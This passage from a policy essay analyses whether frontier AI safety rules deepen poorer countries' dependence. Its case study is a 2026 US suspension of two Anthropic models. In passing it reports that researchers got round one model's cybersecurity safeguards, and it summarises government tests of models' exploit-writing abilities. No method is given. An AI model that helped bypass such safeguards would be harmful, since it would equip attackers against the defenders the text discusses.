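Export controls can also reduce dependence, because they give everyone a reason to look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built their own systems. Today an ordinary phone in Nairobi can use all four, although no African country built any of them. But the European system took until 2016 to offer a worldwide service, and the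 Chinese system took until 2020. Their signals are also free, whereas a country that wants Chinese chips will have to pay for them and hope China will sell them.

### Vetted access

AI companies no longer decide alone who gets vetted access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that several leading developers have let the American government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

Whoever controls the list can attach conditions to it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to ask for political commitments in return for reliable access, such as limits on working with China. The United Arab Emirates accepted similar terms for its AI partnership with the United States. Such a condition deprives a country of an alternative supplier, so it satisfies the third premise.

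The premise is harder to defend when access comes without such conditions. Suppose a cybersecurity agency in Costa Rica asks an American company for access to a restricted model. If the company approves, the agency is safer but relies more on an American supplier. If the company refuses, the agency misses out on protection, but it doesn't lose a way to become independent.

That protection may matter a lot. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published an assessment of Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It is a natural fallback for an agency that can't get approval. They tested it on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most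 serious result, while the best closed models did so on about twenty flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results are probably closer to what an approved customer gets than to what the public gets.

A defender of vetting can say that it protects Costa Rica more than anyone. If a company sold everyone the ability to write exploits, criminals would have it as soon as the agency did, and poorer governments tend to be slower to fix their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A government with little money would get more protection from fixing those than from access to a restricted model.

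This is a strong case for checking customers, but it doesn't settle how to choose them. Criminals can still misuse ordinary accounts or remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a country left off the list may face attackers who are better equipped than its defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski also complain that the American government published no criteria when its restrictions led to the suspension of two models in June 2026. A country that doesn't know the criteria can't work towards meeting them, so it has to rely on its friends in Washington.

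### Limits on open-weight release

If governments stopped developers from publishing weights, Ghana's health ministry would gradually lose the fallback that limits how badly a foreign supplier can treat it. Such a ban would satisfy the third premise more directly than any other rule. But the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, and the limits critics fear most are still proposals.

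In July 2026, after reports that the American government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, an association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies urged the government to keep them available. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. All these companies had money at stake. Start-ups build products on free models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with them.

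An American ban wouldn't bind a ministry in Accra, but it could still affect the ministry if it rents its models. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $1.6 million, not counting a building or electricity. Most users will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, and many of those companies are American. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and have enough hardware to run them, because a government can shut down a hosting service as easily as any other service.

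Open-weight models also leave a country partly dependent on foreign companies. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) point out that SeaLLM, a model for South-East Asian languages, was built on Meta's Llama 2, which came with licence restrictions. Developers of open models also tend to use programming tools from Meta and Google, and Google's tools work especially well with its own cloud service. Losing access to open weights would still reduce a country's independence, because an open-weight model is much easier to move than a closed one.

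The main objection is that a developer can't recall weights after publishing them, and that people can train the safeguards out. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, an online essay, raises the possibility of insurgents in a conflict zone getting hold of a dangerous model. Such insurgents would do the most damage where the state is weakest, so a poor country might reasonably want limits on open release for its own sake.

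Governments could answer this by restricting only models that prove dangerous in tests, since a chatbot doesn't need to be able to write exploits to answer questions about drug doses. But general-purpose models tend to get better at many things at once, so a strict limit on dangerous abilities might eventually rule out all the best open models, including the one Ghana's nurses would need. In that case safety and independence would conflict, and a government would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

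### Who can test a model

Few organisations can test whether a frontier model is dangerous. Government AI safety institutes test models through voluntary arrangements with the developers, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) reports that Kenya is the only African country in their international network. The paper warns of "governance dependency" if Africa has to rely on a system that others are building without it.

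In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that a country that can't test imported AI must rely on evidence from elsewhere, which may leave out what its own people need to know. For example, a UN scientific panel found that AI systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that someone testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon probably wouldn't notice.

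Auditors in poorer countries also have little power over developers. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* describes assessments of systems that ran on clouds and models governed from other parts of the world. Gupta and Reddie add that when testers depend on a company for access, the company can influence what they look for. Testers in London face this problem too, but Britain's institute at least sees some models before release.

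Kenya is free to test models itself, though. A Yoruba speaker with an ordinary subscription can find translation errors, and anyone can read the assessment of Kimi K3 for free. A poorer country saves a lot of money by using foreign evidence about cyberattacks, much as a small country may rely on an American or European agency's review of a new drug. Such reliance becomes harmful mainly when the foreign tests leave out local needs and the country can't afford its own.

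Testing could become a barrier if buyers demanded a certificate from a recognised institute. A developer in Nairobi might then have to pay a foreign laboratory before selling to its own government. Current rules are far from this, and probably no developer in the Global South outside China trains a model large enough to reach the 10^26 threshold.

### Which harms count

The dispute about testing is partly about priorities. Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and where. Deception and help with biological weapons are model risks. A credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers is a deployment risk, and a model that passes every frontier test can still be used this way.

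Anthony and colleagues describe an Indian welfare system that removed 1.9 million claimants as suspected frauds. Reviewers checked 200,000 of them and found that the system had wrongly removed 15,000. If that sample was typical, about 140,000 people lost their benefits by mistake. Some officials trusted the algorithm over the documents that claimants showed them. In Kenya, herders used an American tool to check their cattle for malnourishment. It repeatedly misdiagnosed healthy animals because its developers had trained it on heavier Western breeds.

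Neither tool was a frontier model, so a threshold based on training compute would have missed both. Gupta and Reddie make the same point about the surveillance tools that foreign companies sell to governments in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* goes further, arguing that AI's promoters treat its material harms as irrelevant. It contrasts those harms with the focus on frontier safety at Britain's 2023 summit. That is too harsh a description of the rules. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI used in decisions about welfare or credit, and BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, lists mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI.

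Other writers, including Wiaterek and Perlo in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*, reject the idea that poorer countries must choose between safety and development. Catastrophes would also cross borders. A pandemic started with an AI's help would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospital beds. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* predicts that small groups will use frontier AI to seize power first in countries that import it, because those countries lack the protections that developers' home countries have.

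Orembo agrees that frontier risks are legitimate concerns, so her disagreement with these writers is mostly about what to do first. A Kenyan agency with five AI specialists, for example, can't properly study both biological weapons and credit scoring, and it has good reason to start with credit scoring because those systems are already denying people loans.

It is harder to show that frontier rules cause the neglect. They don't require Kenya to test for biological weapons, and the Indian system made its mistakes before any government had adopted such rules. Evidence that foreign funders had drawn African researchers away from local harms would strengthen the critics' case. Without it, the neglect is a good reason to spend more on preventing those harms, but it doesn't make a country more dependent.

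### Duties on the largest developers

Transparency laws such as California's SB 53 don't limit who may use a model, so the first premise barely applies to them. The third doesn't hold for them unless they raise prices abroad or lead companies to withhold products there.

Higher prices are unlikely to matter much. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI ability has been falling 13-fold a year. If that continued, a company that charged 5 percent more to cover compliance costs would set its customers back by about a week. Gupta and Reddie are right that reporting duties burden small laboratories more, but SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for much larger companies.

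Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. In 2024 Meta kept a model that handles images as well as text out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there, but that mostly hurt Europeans. A European or Californian law would hurt Ghana only if a company dropped the product everywhere or made it worse for everyone. Critics can't assume this would happen, but it could if a law required changes to the model itself.

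### What does safety require?

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess, because governments keep much of the evidence secret and decide for themselves whether their rules are justified. The AI Diffusion Rule cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It also quotes a law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in technology. If leadership is part of security by definition, a rule that keeps other countries a generation behind can never count as excessive. Outsiders need a narrower standard to judge such a rule, such as how much it reduces the risk of a biological attack.

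Gupta and Reddie argue that the American government has no such standard. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule because of the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy, without discussing the weapons the rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. It is difficult to see how security could have required both policies, but this doesn't show which was wrong, since the old rule may have been excessive or the new policy reckless.

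The people who know most tend to have something to gain. Nvidia, which sells the chips, claimed that the AI Diffusion Rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). AI companies that warn about their own models are also advertising how powerful those models are. A columnist in Business Standard observes that most trade restrictions justified by security have turned out to be protectionism, but takes China's plans to restrict its best models as a sign that the worry may be genuine, since China would be giving up influence that it gains from cheap AI. That is some evidence of genuine worry, though a country that is catching up may also just want to keep its best technology for itself.

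Outsiders can check some things without seeing secrets. Governments can publish test results, as Britain and the United States did for Kimi K3, without publishing the exploits. Outsiders can also ask whether a less restrictive rule would achieve the same result.

The November 2026 chip rule does only moderately well on this second check. It addresses a real danger: Tribuna do Paraná reports that the rule followed a Bloomberg investigation that traced restricted chips to a data centre in China. The limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies also applies to American-run data centres, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so it fits its purpose well. But the exemption for American-owned companies in Brazil is harder to justify, since Brazilian companies can't get it even if their suppliers offer the same monthly reports. American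 officials could reply that they can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily. That is a real difference, but a Brazilian company that agreed to regular inspections might be just as safe, so this part of the rule probably goes further than it needs to.

Brazil has no effective way to appeal. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel decided that it could review, at least partly, whether a trade restriction served national security. The United States rejects this view and refused to change its steel and aluminium tariffs after panels ruled against them in 2022.

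In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, the Brazilian columnist Antonelli (2026) accepts that the security reason for the chip rule is serious, but objects that Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure now depend on a foreign power. Both points can be true. Evidence of a real danger may have to stay secret, because publishing a working exploit to prove it would help attackers. But other countries then have to accept the rule on trust, and the more a rule burdens them, the more evidence they can reasonably ask for.

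The table shows how well each kind of rule supports the argument.

| Rule or practice | 1. Restricts building, holding or use | 2. Hits countries without frontier developers hardest | 3. Removes a way to become less dependent | 4. Goes further than safety requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Yes | Partly: it spared close allies | It would have for countries such as India and Brazil, but rarely for the poorest | Disputed |
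| November 2026 chip rule | Yes | Yes, for the countries it names | Probably bargaining power; the effect on learning depends on how many licences BIS refuses | Probably, in exempting only American-owned buyers |
| Vetted access | Yes | Yes | Only if access comes with conditions, such as limits on working with China | Checking customers seems justified; unpublished criteria are hard to defend |
| Limits on open-weight release | They would | Yes, if they covered the best models | Yes, more directly than any other rule | Depends on how dangerous the models are |
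| Safety testing by a few institutes | No, unless buyers require certificates | Yes, where tests leave out local needs | Not yet | No |
| Priority for catastrophic harms | No | Local harms get less attention | Little evidence | Not applicable: the complaint is neglect |
| Transparency duties on large developers | Barely | No | No, unless costs or withheld products reach users abroad | Little sign of it |

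## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most frontier rules stop foreigners from getting something new. In June 2026 the US government went further and barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models already in use abroad. The episode is the clearest evidence so far of the power a producer state has over its companies' foreign customers.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were a single model in two versions: Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

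At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

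The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones and a Chinese open-weight one, could reproduce the most worrying result. If so, foreign hackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with it in an open letter, and the government didn't publish evidence against it.

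The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Export controls normally cover the transfer of a technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein thought the department's authority was plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

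### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 American organisations to resume using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). For a few days, almost nobody without government approval could use either company's newest models.

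The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on procedures for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

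Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. (The controls were still in force on 18 June, the return date some news aggregators give.) On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign users' access to Mythos 5, and the EU's cybersecurity agency didn't get the model until September.

### Reactions abroad

India had more at stake than most countries. It is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models after the United States, with 5.8 percent of use on the Claude website, according to a Deccan Herald article by a director at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The Financial Express reported that a few Indian companies and government agencies had received access to Mythos only that month and were evaluating it for cybersecurity. It isn't clear how many were using Mythos 5, which was three days old, and how many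 still had an earlier version that the order didn't name.

The Deccan Herald article placed the order in a long history of refusals to sell technology to India. Supplier countries restricted sales after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the article argued that each refusal eventually pushed India to develop its own technology. Indian business leaders disagreed about how to respond to the order. Mohandas Pai, a former Infosys executive, wanted the government to set up a technology fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times what India had budgeted for its AI mission over five years. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, thought the government had far better uses for the money. He suggested that Indian organisations use smaller Indian and open Chinese models, according to The Indian Express.

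European politicians reacted much as Indians did. Some called the American power a "kill switch", and Woodward and Rogoyski cite President Macron's warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might be shut off overnight. European companies were calmer. The software firms SAP and Sopra Steria wanted more suppliers rather than isolation, according to Freedom 96.9's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Siemens and Renault said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, Open Source For You reported.

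*Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported on 16 June that Japan had suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. Ten days later, OpenAI restricted its new model at the US government's request. Turning to OpenAI would have given Japan a second supplier, but the US government could have cut off both.

The most concrete response from Latin America came two days after the order, when Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day before Rio's release. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, say that neither release was a coincidence. But building and testing such a model takes longer than a day or two, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of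 the releases. African reactions got very little international coverage.

### Did customers leave?

After the suspension, many people said they would rely less on American AI, but evidence that they did is much harder to find. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. The company had also just released a new model, which might have raised the price anyway.

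The best usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. Gülen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that Chinese models had already reached 61 percent of its traffic in February, before the order. By August, they carried more than 60 percent and American models about 30 percent, according to Fortune (2026). These figures show no sign that the order drove developers away from American models.

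Chinese models' share of American companies' use on OpenRouter may have increased after the order. Park reports in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* that the share reached a weekly peak of 46 percent by mid-2026, and Fortune reports a record 58 percent by mid-July. If the two figures measure the same thing, the rise is large, and the suspension could have contributed, since Americans had lost Fable 5 as well. But the share had been growing quickly since early 2025, and price is a likelier explanation. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Fable 5 cost $50.

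OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a ministry would. Figures for India or Brazil before and after the order would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published any.

The direct damage was probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most companies hadn't yet built either model into their products. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop mid-task, but there can't have been many of them three days after the release. The suspension would have done far more harm if it had come a year later.

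### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described what they called weaponised interdependence. Trade, finance and communication tend to pass through a few central points, because a large hub is usually cheaper or more useful than many small ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

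Both effects have occurred in international banking. Banks around the world send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which then struggled to receive payments for the country's oil.

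Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now works in a similar way, with a handful of products as the hub, and that the June order closed the chokepoint. There is also a little of the panopticon effect, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and has promised to tell the US government about significant misuse. Banks report suspicious payments for similar reasons, and this is far from letting officials read everyone's conversations. But a company in Nairobi could be reported to a foreign government because of what it typed.

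The comparison with SWIFT overstates how hard it is to leave. An Iranian bank couldn't solve its problem by joining another network, because the banks it wanted to pay were still on SWIFT. A software company in Bangalore can switch to another model even if none of its customers do, and it loses only the difference in quality between its old model and the best one it can still get. In June 2026 that difference was modest for most office work, but it may have been large for finding software flaws before hackers did.

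### Access that can go away

The suspension is Woodward and Rogoyski's main evidence that access to American frontier models can be revoked. People had long known that the US government might cut foreigners off, and now it had. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure didn't cover this case, because Anthropic could still provide the service but the law forbade it.

Commercial importance gave foreign customers little protection, because a country can have some bargaining power over an AI company but hardly any over the government that regulates it. Anthropic had good reason to want to keep India, its second-largest market, but the Commerce Department made the decision, and it doesn't earn anything from Indian subscriptions.

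They recommend several precautions:

- Governments should include the loss of a model in their national risk registers, and important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model that they regularly practise switching to.
- Countries should negotiate for guarantees of continued access, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and remedies afterwards.
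- They should pay for computers at home that can run existing models, at a cost of tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and for specialists who can test models. Small countries could share these costs.
- They should keep fixing ordinary security weaknesses.

The American government follows some of this advice itself. A week before the suspension, the president told national-security agencies in a memorandum to use models from a range of suppliers and to keep control of the systems that run them.

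The second suggestion is the hardest for poorer countries to follow. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for a country as capable as Britain, the remaining problem is mostly diplomatic. But Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, and the US government has reasons to continue that cooperation. Malawi has much less to offer in return for a guarantee. It could join other African countries in asking for one, or work on the fallback, which doesn't depend on a US promise.

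Some people think such worries are overblown because export controls on software don't last. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the mathematics spread anyway, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can do a lot of harm before they fail. That is true, but if controls do eventually fail, a fallback is needed only until an equally good model is available elsewhere, which makes it cheaper than permanent independence.

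The June 2026 suspension may also turn out to be an exception. The order ended within three weeks, and in November Anthropic released a newer Fable to the general public. But Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and Washington's request to OpenAI two weeks after the order supports their view. A ministry doesn't need to know whether another suspension will happen before it prepares a fallback.

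### Domination more than dependency

The suspension closely fits the idea of domination. The Commerce Department acted at its own discretion, without warning or published criteria. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in an American court on 23 June, but a user in Lagos had no obvious way to contest it. Restoring access doesn't answer the charge of domination, because one party can dominate another without currently interfering, and Lutnick expressly kept the power to interfere again.

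The order treated France and Japan no better than Kenya. This shows that the government wasn't trying to hold poorer countries back, and it weakens any claim that frontier rules single out the Global South. But equal treatment doesn't make Kenya any less exposed, which some defences of the order miss. If allies couldn't get an exemption, a country with less influence could hardly expect one.

National security is a better defence, because a government that learns of a serious threat may have to act within hours, and explaining itself in public could help attackers. But the government could have shown its evidence to allied governments in confidence, or published an account after Anthropic had fixed the problem. Emergency powers are much less troubling if someone independent later checks whether the emergency was real.

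The best reply to the critique is that the order took away little. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models. The government had complete control over foreigners' access to Fable 5 but not over their access to AI in general, so its power was arbitrary but limited. That power would be far less limited if the government switched off every American model at once, or if Fable 5 had been years ahead of every other model.

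The episode is weaker evidence of dependency. Nineteen days without a new model didn't noticeably change what India produces or whom it trains. A suspension also gives customers a reason to look for alternatives to American suppliers, as the chip licences do, and it doesn't make switching harder.

### Would a fairer procedure have had the same effect?

Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but it objected that the law should set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order followed no such process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power earlier that month, along with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The company had reason to worry about politics because it was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk,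 though it would presumably want a fair hearing from any government.

The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government publish its criteria, give notice and allow appeals. Before suspending a model already in use, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

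The requirement for a written finding might have prevented the suspension. If Anthropic's tests were right and weaker models could do the same things, the government would have struggled to show broad harm from Fable 5 in particular. The article says, more cautiously, that the restriction might still have happened. The time limit wouldn't have helped, because the suspension lasted only nineteen days.

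If the government had met these requirements and issued the order anyway, foreigners would have lost the same models. But they would have had time to prepare and criteria for judging how likely it was to happen again, which would make the power less arbitrary. The article's safeguards, however, are designed mainly for American companies and Congress. An Indian security agency would have to hope that Anthropic appealed and that the company's interests matched its own. To have its own say, India would need something like the consultation that Woodward and Rogoyski propose.

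Advance notice could even have made things worse for foreigners. Anthropic cut off Americans only because it had no time to work out who was American. With a few weeks' warning, it might have built a nationality check and cut off only foreigners. Because the National Security Agency and many American companies also lost Mythos 5, Washington had a strong reason to settle the dispute quickly. It would have had much less reason if only foreigners had lost access.

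## The argument that safety rules can be separated from dependence

Defenders of frontier rules often answer the critics by saying that safety is one problem and dependence another. Whether they are right depends on what it means to separate the two. There are four possible claims:

- Origin: the dependence came before the rules and has other causes.
- Operation: the dependence would survive if governments repealed the rules.
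- Design: governments could get the same safety from rules that add nothing to dependence.
- Politics: the governments and companies that hold the power would accept such rules.

If the claims about origin and operation are true, critics have mostly blamed dependence on the wrong cause. The claims about design and politics matter more to a health ministry in Ghana because they are about things that could change.

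### Which came first

The dependence is older than the rules. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, targeting China, and most duties on frontier developers date from 2025 or later. Effoduh and colleagues note that only 36 percent of Africans used the internet in 2021, when the world average was above 60 percent, and that about 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022. Skilled people were also leaving. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

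Even without safety rules, cost would have kept most countries from developing frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that most low- and middle-income countries could not afford to develop general-purpose AI and had no companies that could pay for it on their own.

Critics can accept all this and reply that the rules and the dependence have a common cause. Chips, money and engineers are concentrated in two countries, which makes everyone else dependent and also lets those two governments make rules that foreigners can't escape. Washington could bar foreigners from Fable 5 because an American company made it and nobody else sold anything quite as good. If companies in thirty countries had made equally good models, the order would have inconvenienced Anthropic but affected hardly anyone abroad. So a rule may be made for reasons unrelated to dependence and still get much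 of its power over foreigners from it.

### If every rule vanished tomorrow

If every frontier safety rule disappeared, including the companies' own policies, a Brazilian company could order chips without waiting for a licence. Costa Rica's cybersecurity agency and the criminals it defends against could both buy the best hacking model on the market.

Most other things stay the same. A ChatGPT subscription still costs $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at at least 20 percent of the average income in low-income countries. Ghana's cloud contract is still as hard to leave. The American programme for exporting AI packages also continues, and it promotes reliance on American technology without any safety motive.

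Some countries would still have no access. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, people in Syria and Iran could not officially use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and Venezuelans could use only Gemini. Sanctions and foreign policy explain most of these exclusions better than fear of what a model might do. The US government would also keep its general powers over exports, so it could order another suspension and give a different reason.

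Repealing the safety rules might even deepen dependence in some places. Hospitals and banks would have to buy more protection if attacks on them became more common, and the best would come from the same few American companies.

Repeal would therefore barely reduce Malawi's dependence. The effect on Brazil or Malaysia is less clear, because five years of unrestricted access to chips might let local companies build something that the licences now prevent. The chip licences may also not count as safety rules. If their main purpose is to hold back China, the critics' best example of a harmful safety rule is an example of great-power rivalry instead. That would strengthen the case for separability, though Brazilian companies would still face the same restrictions.

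### A free model with nothing to run it on

Suppose the rules stay, but Malawi receives a free copy of the best frontier model, with a permanent right to use it. If the model has a trillion weights at half a byte each, it fits on a portable drive. Nobody abroad can switch it off, but when it arrives, Malawi has no machines that can run it.

If Malawi were given a model, it would still have to rent the computers to run it. *From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at less than 1 percent, though the continent has 18 percent of the world's people. The gift would therefore replace reliance on a model company with reliance on a cloud company. That is an improvement, since several cloud companies could run the same model and Malawi could move between them. But most of the big ones are American, and the US government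 could order all of those to stop running it.

Malawi could also buy its own machines. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $1.6 million and, with cooling, use roughly 90 kilowatts. A government could afford that, but the machines would serve a few ministries, not twenty million citizens. It would also need engineers to maintain them and a steady electricity supply. Malawi could keep its copy of the model permanently, but after two years the copy would be two years out of date.

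Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds AI projects, make the same point about engineers in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*. They describe a machine-learning engineer in London who can test a new idea every thirty minutes, while her counterpart in Lagos, working on the same crop forecasts, may wait days between runs. They think the main obstacle is now infrastructure rather than access to models.

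This thought experiment helps defenders of some rules more than others. It suggests that limits on exporting weights take little from a country that couldn't run them anyway. But Malawi lacks chips, so rules that make chips harder to get are much more likely to add to its dependence.

### The South's own interest in safety

People in poorer countries have their own reasons to want frontier AI to be safe. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that AI able to match or outdo people at most kinds of valuable work could do the most damage in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour. They warn of harsher economic conditions, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination and AI that nobody can control. The economic warning is close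 to Prebisch's. If companies automate the work they used to send abroad, these countries' labour will buy fewer imports than before, as happened with copper exports.

Frontier rules address only part of this list. Testing models for dangerous abilities may make wars less deadly and a loss of control less likely. But no frontier rule stops an American bank from replacing its call centre in Manila with software.

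Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, treat safety and sovereignty as parts of the same cause. They want an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. They found that, of the African states for which they had data, only 26.8 percent had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

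Some evidence suggests that poorer countries have weaker defences. The World Bank found weak cybersecurity capacity in 77 percent of the emerging economies whose financial sectors face the highest risks, and in 12 percent of high-income countries, according to *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers only the riskiest emerging economies. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites an INTERPOL report, based on information from 36 countries, which found that AI played a part in 55 percent of reported African cybercrime. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, and scammers don't need a frontier model to write emails with a chatbot.

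Misuse of frontier models has reached Africa. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic documented people using Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The case studies included Kenya, Sudan, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

In April 2026 India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned that banks' defences might not be good enough against Mythos and similar models (Das and Panda, 2026, *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos*). She urged the banks to work out together what they needed to invest.

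African governments have mostly had other priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* examined AI strategies from thirteen African countries and rated the emphasis on development high in all of them. It rated attention to safety low in six and high only in Nigeria and Morocco. One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments whose people still lack clinics and electricity. The essay says this explanation has some merit but is incomplete, partly because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already doing harm. Still, a government may have good reason to spend its next million dollars on clinics. The claim that the South wants frontier safety is more clearly true of its researchers than of its governments.

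### Why a shared interest doesn't settle who decides

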